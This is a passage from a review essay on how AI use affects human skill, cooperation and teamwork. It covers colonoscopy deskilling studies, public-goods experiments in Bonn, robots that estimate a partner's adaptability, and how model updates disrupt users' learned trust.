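Two trials in Fan's review tested people later, with opposite results. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Contractor and Reyes (2026), with 211 supervised participants, found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked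 the assistant for explanations, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. Here too, people chose how to use the AI, so more motivated students may have asked for more explanations.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Relying on AI could keep students from learning a skill, and it could also erode skills that experienced professionals already have. In colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at clinics that had introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced the system to 22.4% afterwards.

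The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats the fall as a signal that needs confirmation.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to a full removal test. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures in Norway, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. These are the shares of procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

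| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After it was removed, no gain remained once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each procedure. The group's overall detection rate was still higher than at the start, but the three inexperienced doctors with the lowest initial rates had done 299 of the group's 678 procedures in the first stage and only 56 of 476 in the last, which raised the overall rate. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues had predicted that doctors would learn from the AI and keep the benefit, but they found no lasting learning or loss.

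Chance alone probably doesn't explain why the two studies differ. The fall that Budzyń and colleagues reported corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. In the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, the 95% confidence intervals for the change after removal are 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones, so both exclude a fall that large. But the Norwegian study did not count growths smaller than 5 mm. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, small growths made up much of what the AI helped doctors find, so doctors could have become worse at spotting them without affecting the Norwegian figures. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, and by the end the inexperienced doctors had at least another year of practice, which may have concealed a small loss.

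### When other people may be using AI

An AI can also affect how a person treats others even if she has never used it. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, put students and other volunteers from the University of Bonn's pool into groups of four. Each person received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to a common pot. Every token given returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so the giver lost 0.6 but the group as a whole gained.

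The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half of them knew that the same rule applied to their whole group, and they gave 9.53 tokens on average. The others knew that some members might be using AI, and they gave 7.39, or 22% less. (The 29% reported in the paper is the difference as a share of the lower figure.) The difference was only narrowly significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042).

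People predicted that group members who might use AI would contribute 7.28 tokens on average, not significantly less than the 7.79 predicted in the other group. But they thought that other people would consider a smaller contribution appropriate (6.61 tokens instead of 8.64), and they felt less close to these members. Atella-Suri and Kube also asked how much people would give for each possible average contribution by the others. About as many people as in the other group gave more when others gave more, but their reciprocity was weaker. They added 0.14 fewer tokens for each extra token from the others, even though humans still made every final decision.

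In a second game, each group's reward depended on its least hard-working member. Effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4, even though the researchers had expected AI to help. They reasoned that a good adviser would see that everyone gains if everyone works hard.

Resentment could explain these results as well as suspicion of AI could. People learned that they could not use a tool that others perhaps could, and they might have reacted the same way to a calculator or a paid adviser. Adding a group with one of those instead of AI would separate the two explanations. Suspicion would have had some basis, though, because when the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant for advice on the first game 100 times, it recommended giving nothing 95 times. Google's Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times.

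Spillover does not always occur. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2025) in which people saw partners with AI assistance as more competitive and less warm, but overall cooperation did not change significantly. Mutzner and colleagues found that being in a group with a supposed AI did not clearly affect how people played a later prisoner's dilemma. Harrell and Traeger found weaker reciprocity in networks with bots, but the bots were still present. The evidence that AI affects how people treat each other is therefore strongest while they know or suspect that AI is involved. None of these experiments measured how quickly participants' trust in each other returned after they were told the AI had gone.

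### Supporting a decision or replacing it

Shirado and colleagues attribute their results to whether a machine supports a person's decision or replaces it. Drivers kept taking turns when automatic braking gave them more time to decide, but stopped taking turns when automatic steering decided for them. A chatbot that gives hints differs from one that gives answers in much the same way, so the explanation might apply to skill as well as reciprocity.

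The evidence on skill is fairly good. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the two kinds of chatbot, and only the one that gave answers lowered exam scores. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), which Fan reviews, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts. They improved by almost one standard deviation. Yao (2026) found that signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller skill gains among competitive programmers who used it in place of practice, but not among those who used it alongside practice. Yao's result is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the two trials.

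Fan warns that researchers have randomised what the AI offers but never how much of the thinking people do. A student can click through hints without thinking, or study a complete answer until she understands it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, some people got answers and others got explanations from the same sidebar. "Supporting" therefore describes a way of using an AI at least as much as a kind of AI. Leaving more of the work to the person also isn't always better. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), students who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only prompts to reflect. The prompts left all the thinking to the students, and many didn't act on them.

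In colonoscopy, the distinction between AI that supports a doctor's judgement and AI that replaces part of her work is vague. The AI marks a spot and the doctor decides whether it matters, so the AI supports her judgement, but it also does some of the searching for her. If her unaided detection falls, we can say that the AI replaced her search, and if detection holds steady, we can say that it supported her decision. Because the distinction can explain either result, it can't be used to predict which will occur. To make it testable, researchers would have to name the part of the task that the AI takes over, predict that only this part will get worse, and measure it separately after removing the AI.

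The explanation is weaker for reciprocity. Automatic steering took over a decision and changed the payoffs at the same time, and the group with both systems only partly separates these effects. In Bonn, AI could at most advise its users, yet contributions fell among people who did not use it, so leaving decisions to humans was not enough to preserve reciprocity there.

A better test would have the machine take turns for the drivers, swerving one car in the first round and the other in the second. This would completely replace the drivers' decisions while keeping the pattern of favours and its payoffs. If the drivers stopped giving way once the researchers switched the machine off, replacing their decisions would be the cause. If they went on taking turns, the harm in the original experiment probably came from what the steering led them to expect of each other.

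## Whether human-machine teams settle into stable cooperation

Research on human-machine teams mostly studies shared tasks, in which a person and a machine divide the roles and try to predict each other's next move. They want the same outcome, unlike the drivers on the single road, who each wanted to cross first. Partners with the same goal can still fail to coordinate, as when two movers carrying a table out of a room get stuck because one turns it clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Yasseri and colleagues add that members of such teams need shared mental models, meaning matching expectations about what each can do and is responsible for.

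The difference from the prisoner's dilemma shows in the payoffs. Suppose a person and a robot carry the table, and the team earns these invented scores:

| | Robot turns clockwise | Robot turns anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Person turns clockwise** | 11 | 0 |
| **Person turns anticlockwise** | 0 | 10 |

Neither partner gains here by failing to cooperate. The person does best by matching the robot, so she should turn clockwise if she thinks the robot has at least a 10/21 chance (about 48%) of doing the same. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, so a team can be stable in the game-theoretic sense while using the worse plan. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that most real tasks have several equilibria even if the person and robot have identical goals. Without some signal, neither can know which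 equilibrium the other will choose.

### Estimating how willing a person is to adapt

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, designed a method for a robot to take a middle course between always following the person's plan and always keeping to its own. In their example, the robot can leave the room facing the door, which gives its sensor a clear view of the exit, or facing away from it. Facing the door is better, but a newcomer may not know that.

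They assume that a person remembers only the last few steps. When her plan differs from the robot's, she switches to the robot's plan with probability α, which they call her adaptability. At α = 1 she switches at once, and at α = 0 she never does. The robot can observe the angle of the table and the plans both sides have followed in the last three steps. It can't observe α, so it has to estimate it:

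1. The robot begins by turning the table towards the better goal.
2. If the person turns it the other way, the table doesn't move, and the robot registers whether she switches or insists at the next step.
3. It updates its estimate of α.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account how she is likely to respond.

The update multiplies the old probability of each value of α by the chance that a person with that value would have done what she did. That chance is α if she switched and 1 − α if she insisted. The robot then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Starting from equal probabilities for five values, and ignoring a small allowance for random moves, this gives:

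| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| **She insists once** | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| **She insists twice** | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| **She switches at once** | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

One or two responses are therefore enough to distinguish most stubborn people from most adaptable ones. The robot keeps to its own plan with an adaptable person but follows a stubborn person's plan, because otherwise they would never get the table out of the room.

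### When both sides give way

Memory matters because two partners who both adapt can keep missing each other. Suppose that after a disagreement the person switches with probability a and the robot, independently, with probability r. They agree at the next step only if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

a(1 − r) + r(1 − a).

If one always switches and the other never does, they agree at once. If each switches half the time, they have a 50% chance of agreeing at each step. If both always switch, they never agree, like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side.

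In a pilot study in which the robot's model of the person went back only one step, person and robot swapped plans back and forth in 23% of cases. When the person returned to her original plan, which the robot had just adopted and left again, the robot counted this as her adapting to the robot. With a memory of three steps, it could recognise that she was going back to her own preference. Willingness to adapt can thus make a team less stable in the second sense, where small errors die out.

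### Results with a table and a robot arm

The main experiment was online and had 69 participants, who clicked to choose a direction and watched a video of the table turning. The researchers nudged them towards the worse plan by making it look closer, and excluded anyone who preferred the robot's plan from the start. One group worked with the adaptive robot, and another with a robot that always stuck to its own plan. The third used cross-training, in which the person and robot swap roles so the robot can learn the person's preferences.

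By the last trial, 13 of 23 people (57%) with the adaptive robot had switched to its plan, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) after cross-training. People also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the inflexible one, though they were not significantly more satisfied with the teamwork. The evidence for the differences in switching and trust is thin. The reported p-value for switching was 0.036, which rises to about 0.07 with a standard correction for small samples, and the p-value for trustworthiness was 0.048.

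Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, repeated the comparison with a real robot arm. Each of 51 participants used a joystick to direct the arm towards one of two bottles. The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other. Only the arm's own movements affected the task, so a robot maximising only these points could have ignored the joystick. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted up to 0.32 points for every step on which the robot's goal seemed to differ from the person's.

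These numbers determine how long holding out is worthwhile. If a person switches with probability α at each step, the disagreement lasts 1/α steps on average and costs 0.32/α points. The better bottle is worth only 1 point more, so a robot that knew α should hold out only if α is above 0.32. (This leaves out time limits and the lower weight the robot gives to later rewards.)

In the last of three trials, 9 of the 16 people with the adaptive arm directed it to the bottle they had not originally wanted. Only 2 of the 17 people whose arm always followed their preference changed bottles at any point. Trust in the adaptive arm averaged 3.94 out of 5, which was significantly higher than trust in an arm that ignored people's preferences and not significantly different from trust in the arm that always followed them.

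But the researchers decided which bottle was better by asking each participant which one they wanted first and then assigning the higher score to the other. This is a sound way to test whether people will change their minds for a robot, but it can't show that the team did better work, since "performance" measured how often the team followed the robot's preference. The table's better plan was also an assumption. If a robot is programmed to prefer the worse plan, the same method will lead adaptable people into it, and only stubborn people will get a good result. A team can therefore agree quickly and trust each other without being stable in the third sense, where the result stays good for the person.

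### Commands and reasons

A robot that can speak can choose between two equilibria more easily. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) had the robot say things like "Let's rotate the table clockwise". Every participant in that group switched to the robot's plan, compared with 60% of those whose robot only moved the table, and trust was about the same in both groups. Giving a reason worked less well, and many people doubted the robot when it said that it thought it knew the best way.

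People only had to learn from the command what the robot would do. They could confirm this by turning the same way, but they could not confirm that its choice was best. They could likewise check the rules that GPT-5.2 announced in the prisoner's dilemma.

People may also follow a robot temporarily without accepting its plan. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, call this partial adaptation. People often begin with a wrong idea of what the robot can do and change their actions as they see the results. A robot that plans with a model of this behavior may sometimes fail on purpose to show its partner early on what it can't do. If the partner takes the failure as a sign of general incompetence, the loss of trust could outweigh the benefit of the lesson.

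### Whether earned trust makes people follow

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa predicted that trust would build up over repeated interaction, making people more willing to follow a robot that had earlier given way to them. They tested this with 43 people. After two trials with the table, the researchers reset the robot's estimate of α, and the robot tried again to get people to adopt its plan.

The first half of the prediction was correct. People who had insisted on their own plan trusted the robot more after it gave way. But only 3 of the 23 (13%) followed its plan in the second part. The group had also become more confident that they could do the task, and their own plan had just worked. At the beginning, people with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves had been more likely to adapt. The robot's giving way increased both trust and self-confidence, which seem to have had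 opposite effects on whether people adapted.

A further experiment suggests that people learn to wait for the robot to give way. After carrying the table, 58 people met the same robot in a corridor and had to pass it on one side or the other. Of those who had insisted on their plan with the table, 79% insisted again. Several explained that they expected the robot to switch again, as it had last time. Of those who had adapted to the robot with the table, only half adapted in the corridor.

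Some people are probably more stubborn than others, and behaviour in the first task explained only about 12% of the variation in the second. The comments still point to a weakness in the model. It treats α as a fixed trait, but Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people may become less adaptable as they come to see the robot as more adaptable. If so, a robot that rewards people for insisting would lead them to insist more. The stakes were low here, because the worse plan still got the table out of the room, but the incentive to insist resembles the incentive to exploit a partner who cooperates unconditionally.

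### Experts and classifiers that correct each other

In the robot experiments, each side learned how the other behaved. Both sides may also need to get better at the task. *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* argues for joint learning because human experts can't read every message that might signal a medical problem or a cyberattack, and a classifier that can read them all may miss the context. It treats the expert and the AI as partners. A related position paper, *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, takes one of its models from Havruta, the Jewish tradition of studying texts in pairs.

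Te'eni and colleagues (2023) developed the idea into a theory in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* and applied it to classifying messages. *Socioduality* (Çögenli, 2026) reports that experts and machine-learning models in this work went through several cycles, with feedback from each side informing the classification that followed. In ordinary training, the expert's labels correct the model, but the expert learns nothing from the model.

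An expert and a classifier that work together can come to agree more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose they disagree about 30 of 100 messages in the first cycle and 5 in the last. The classifier may have learned from the expert, or the expert from the classifier. They may also have drifted towards a shared error, much as Glickman and Sharot's participants took on the bias of the AI they worked with. Disagreement would fall in all three cases, so researchers would need messages labelled by experts who had never worked with that classifier to tell whether the pair had improved.

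### How an update can break a working team

A team can also lose what it has learned when a company replaces the machine. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. A new version is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, where she has no reason to look for them.

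The researchers tested this with a game in which people sorted boxes into defective and sound ones with the help of an AI named Marvin. For each box, a player could accept Marvin's answer or work out the right one for no pay. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted everything would earn nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning which boxes Marvin got wrong, for example blue squares.

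Halfway through the 150 boxes, the accuracy of Marvin, the AI, rose from 80% to 85% for the groups that received an update. Players did better if the new version made errors only where the old one had. If it also made errors in new places, they earned less than players whose Marvin was not updated. Earnings levelled off as people learned Marvin's faults, fell after the update and then levelled off again.

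The payoffs show how large such a loss can be. Take a player who has learned the old faults perfectly, and suppose that in the worst case all 15 errors per 100 boxes are in new places:

| Per 100 boxes | Correct answers accepted | Errors accepted | Worked out herself | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old Marvin** | 80 | 0 | 20 | $3.20 |
| **New Marvin, errors only in old places, old habits** | 80 | 0 | 20 | $3.20 |
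| **New Marvin, errors in new places, old habits** | 65 | 15 | 20 | $0.20 |
| **New Marvin, once she knows its faults** | 85 | 0 | 15 | $3.40 |

After the update, her old habits lead her to accept all of Marvin's errors and spend effort on 20 boxes that it now gets right. Telling her only that Marvin had changed would not help much, because she needs to know where the new errors are. If she responded by working out every answer herself, she would earn nothing, 20 cents less than if she had carried on as before.

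The example also suggests some caution about the experiment. While she follows her old habits she loses $3.00 per 100 boxes, and once she has relearned she gains only 20 cents per 100 over the old version, so she needs 15 boxes handled the new way to make up for each one handled the old way. To break even over the 75 boxes left after the update, she would have to learn the new faults within about five boxes, and she would see fewer than one error on average in that many. In a game that short, an update like this is almost bound to lower her total earnings. Someone who used the same version for years could come out ahead.

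The tenant would probably relearn more slowly outside the game, because she wouldn't see the result of every decision. Suppose she has learned to check what her assistant says about notice periods but to trust it on deposits. If an update reverses its strengths, she will keep checking notice periods even though the assistant is now reliable on them.

### Updates that respect what people have learned

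Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

In the worst case above, the score is 65/80, or 81%. The researchers also trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions were better overall in all six comparisons, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. With 25 times as much data, these classifiers changed more than most products do between versions, so the scores may exaggerate the usual problem, but they do show that ordinary training does nothing to protect what users have learned.

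The proposed remedy changes what the new version learns to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right.

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. Another variant trained the new model to imitate the old one's answers, which also encouraged it to copy the old mistakes.

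People who use the same system have learned different things about it. A doctor who sees only children isn't affected if an update gets worse on elderly patients. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapts the penalty to each user. It tested this on six simulated users, who represented groups such as husbands or unmarried people. With the best variant for each user, the improvement ranged from about 4% to 60%. To get this benefit, a company would have to maintain different versions for different customers, and users with mistaken habits would receive models fitted to those mistakes.

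### Team performance and the length of the studies

A team's accuracy depends on how its members resolve disagreements as well as on how accurate each member is. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, and their errors are independent. If they always choose the right answer when either has it, the team is right 94% of the time. If they always choose the wrong one when they disagree, the team is right only 56% of the time, which is worse than either alone. If the person always follows the AI, the team is right 80% of the time, and the person contributes nothing.

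Çögenli cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that knowing how well a person and an AI each perform alone isn't enough to predict how well they will perform together. The team's performance can also depend on the person's experience. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, only the inexperienced doctors found more growths with the AI.

Çögenli adds that final results don't show how a team reached them. One person may accept an AI's answer after checking it and another without reading it, and the results are the same as long as the AI is right. He proposes recording sequences of at least three moves, in which one side acts, the other responds, and that response affects what the first side does next. This is a sensible way to look for reciprocity, but he has tried it on only six conversations, and AI models did the coding.

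Most of the experiments are also too short to show whether a team stays stable. People carried the table two to four times, directed the robot arm three times and sorted 150 boxes. Many are small as well. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of research on how people and machines adapt to each other, includes studies with 69, 36 and 7 participants. Such experiments can show a team reaching agreement and, in Bansal and colleagues' game, recovering from one disruption, but not whether people keep checking a partner that has been reliable for a year or recover as well from the fifth update as from the first. Yasseri and colleagues call for studies that follow the person, the machine and their interaction over many rounds or longer periods.

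Records of ordinary use cover more time, but companies such as OpenAI and Cursor keep updating their systems. A single small update may do little harm, but if updates arrive faster than people can learn the new faults, the team may never reach the higher earnings in the last row of the table, even though each version is more accurate than the one before. Changes in a programmer's habits over six months with a coding agent then reflect both her learning and the updates to the agent, and researchers can separate the two only if some users keep the old version.
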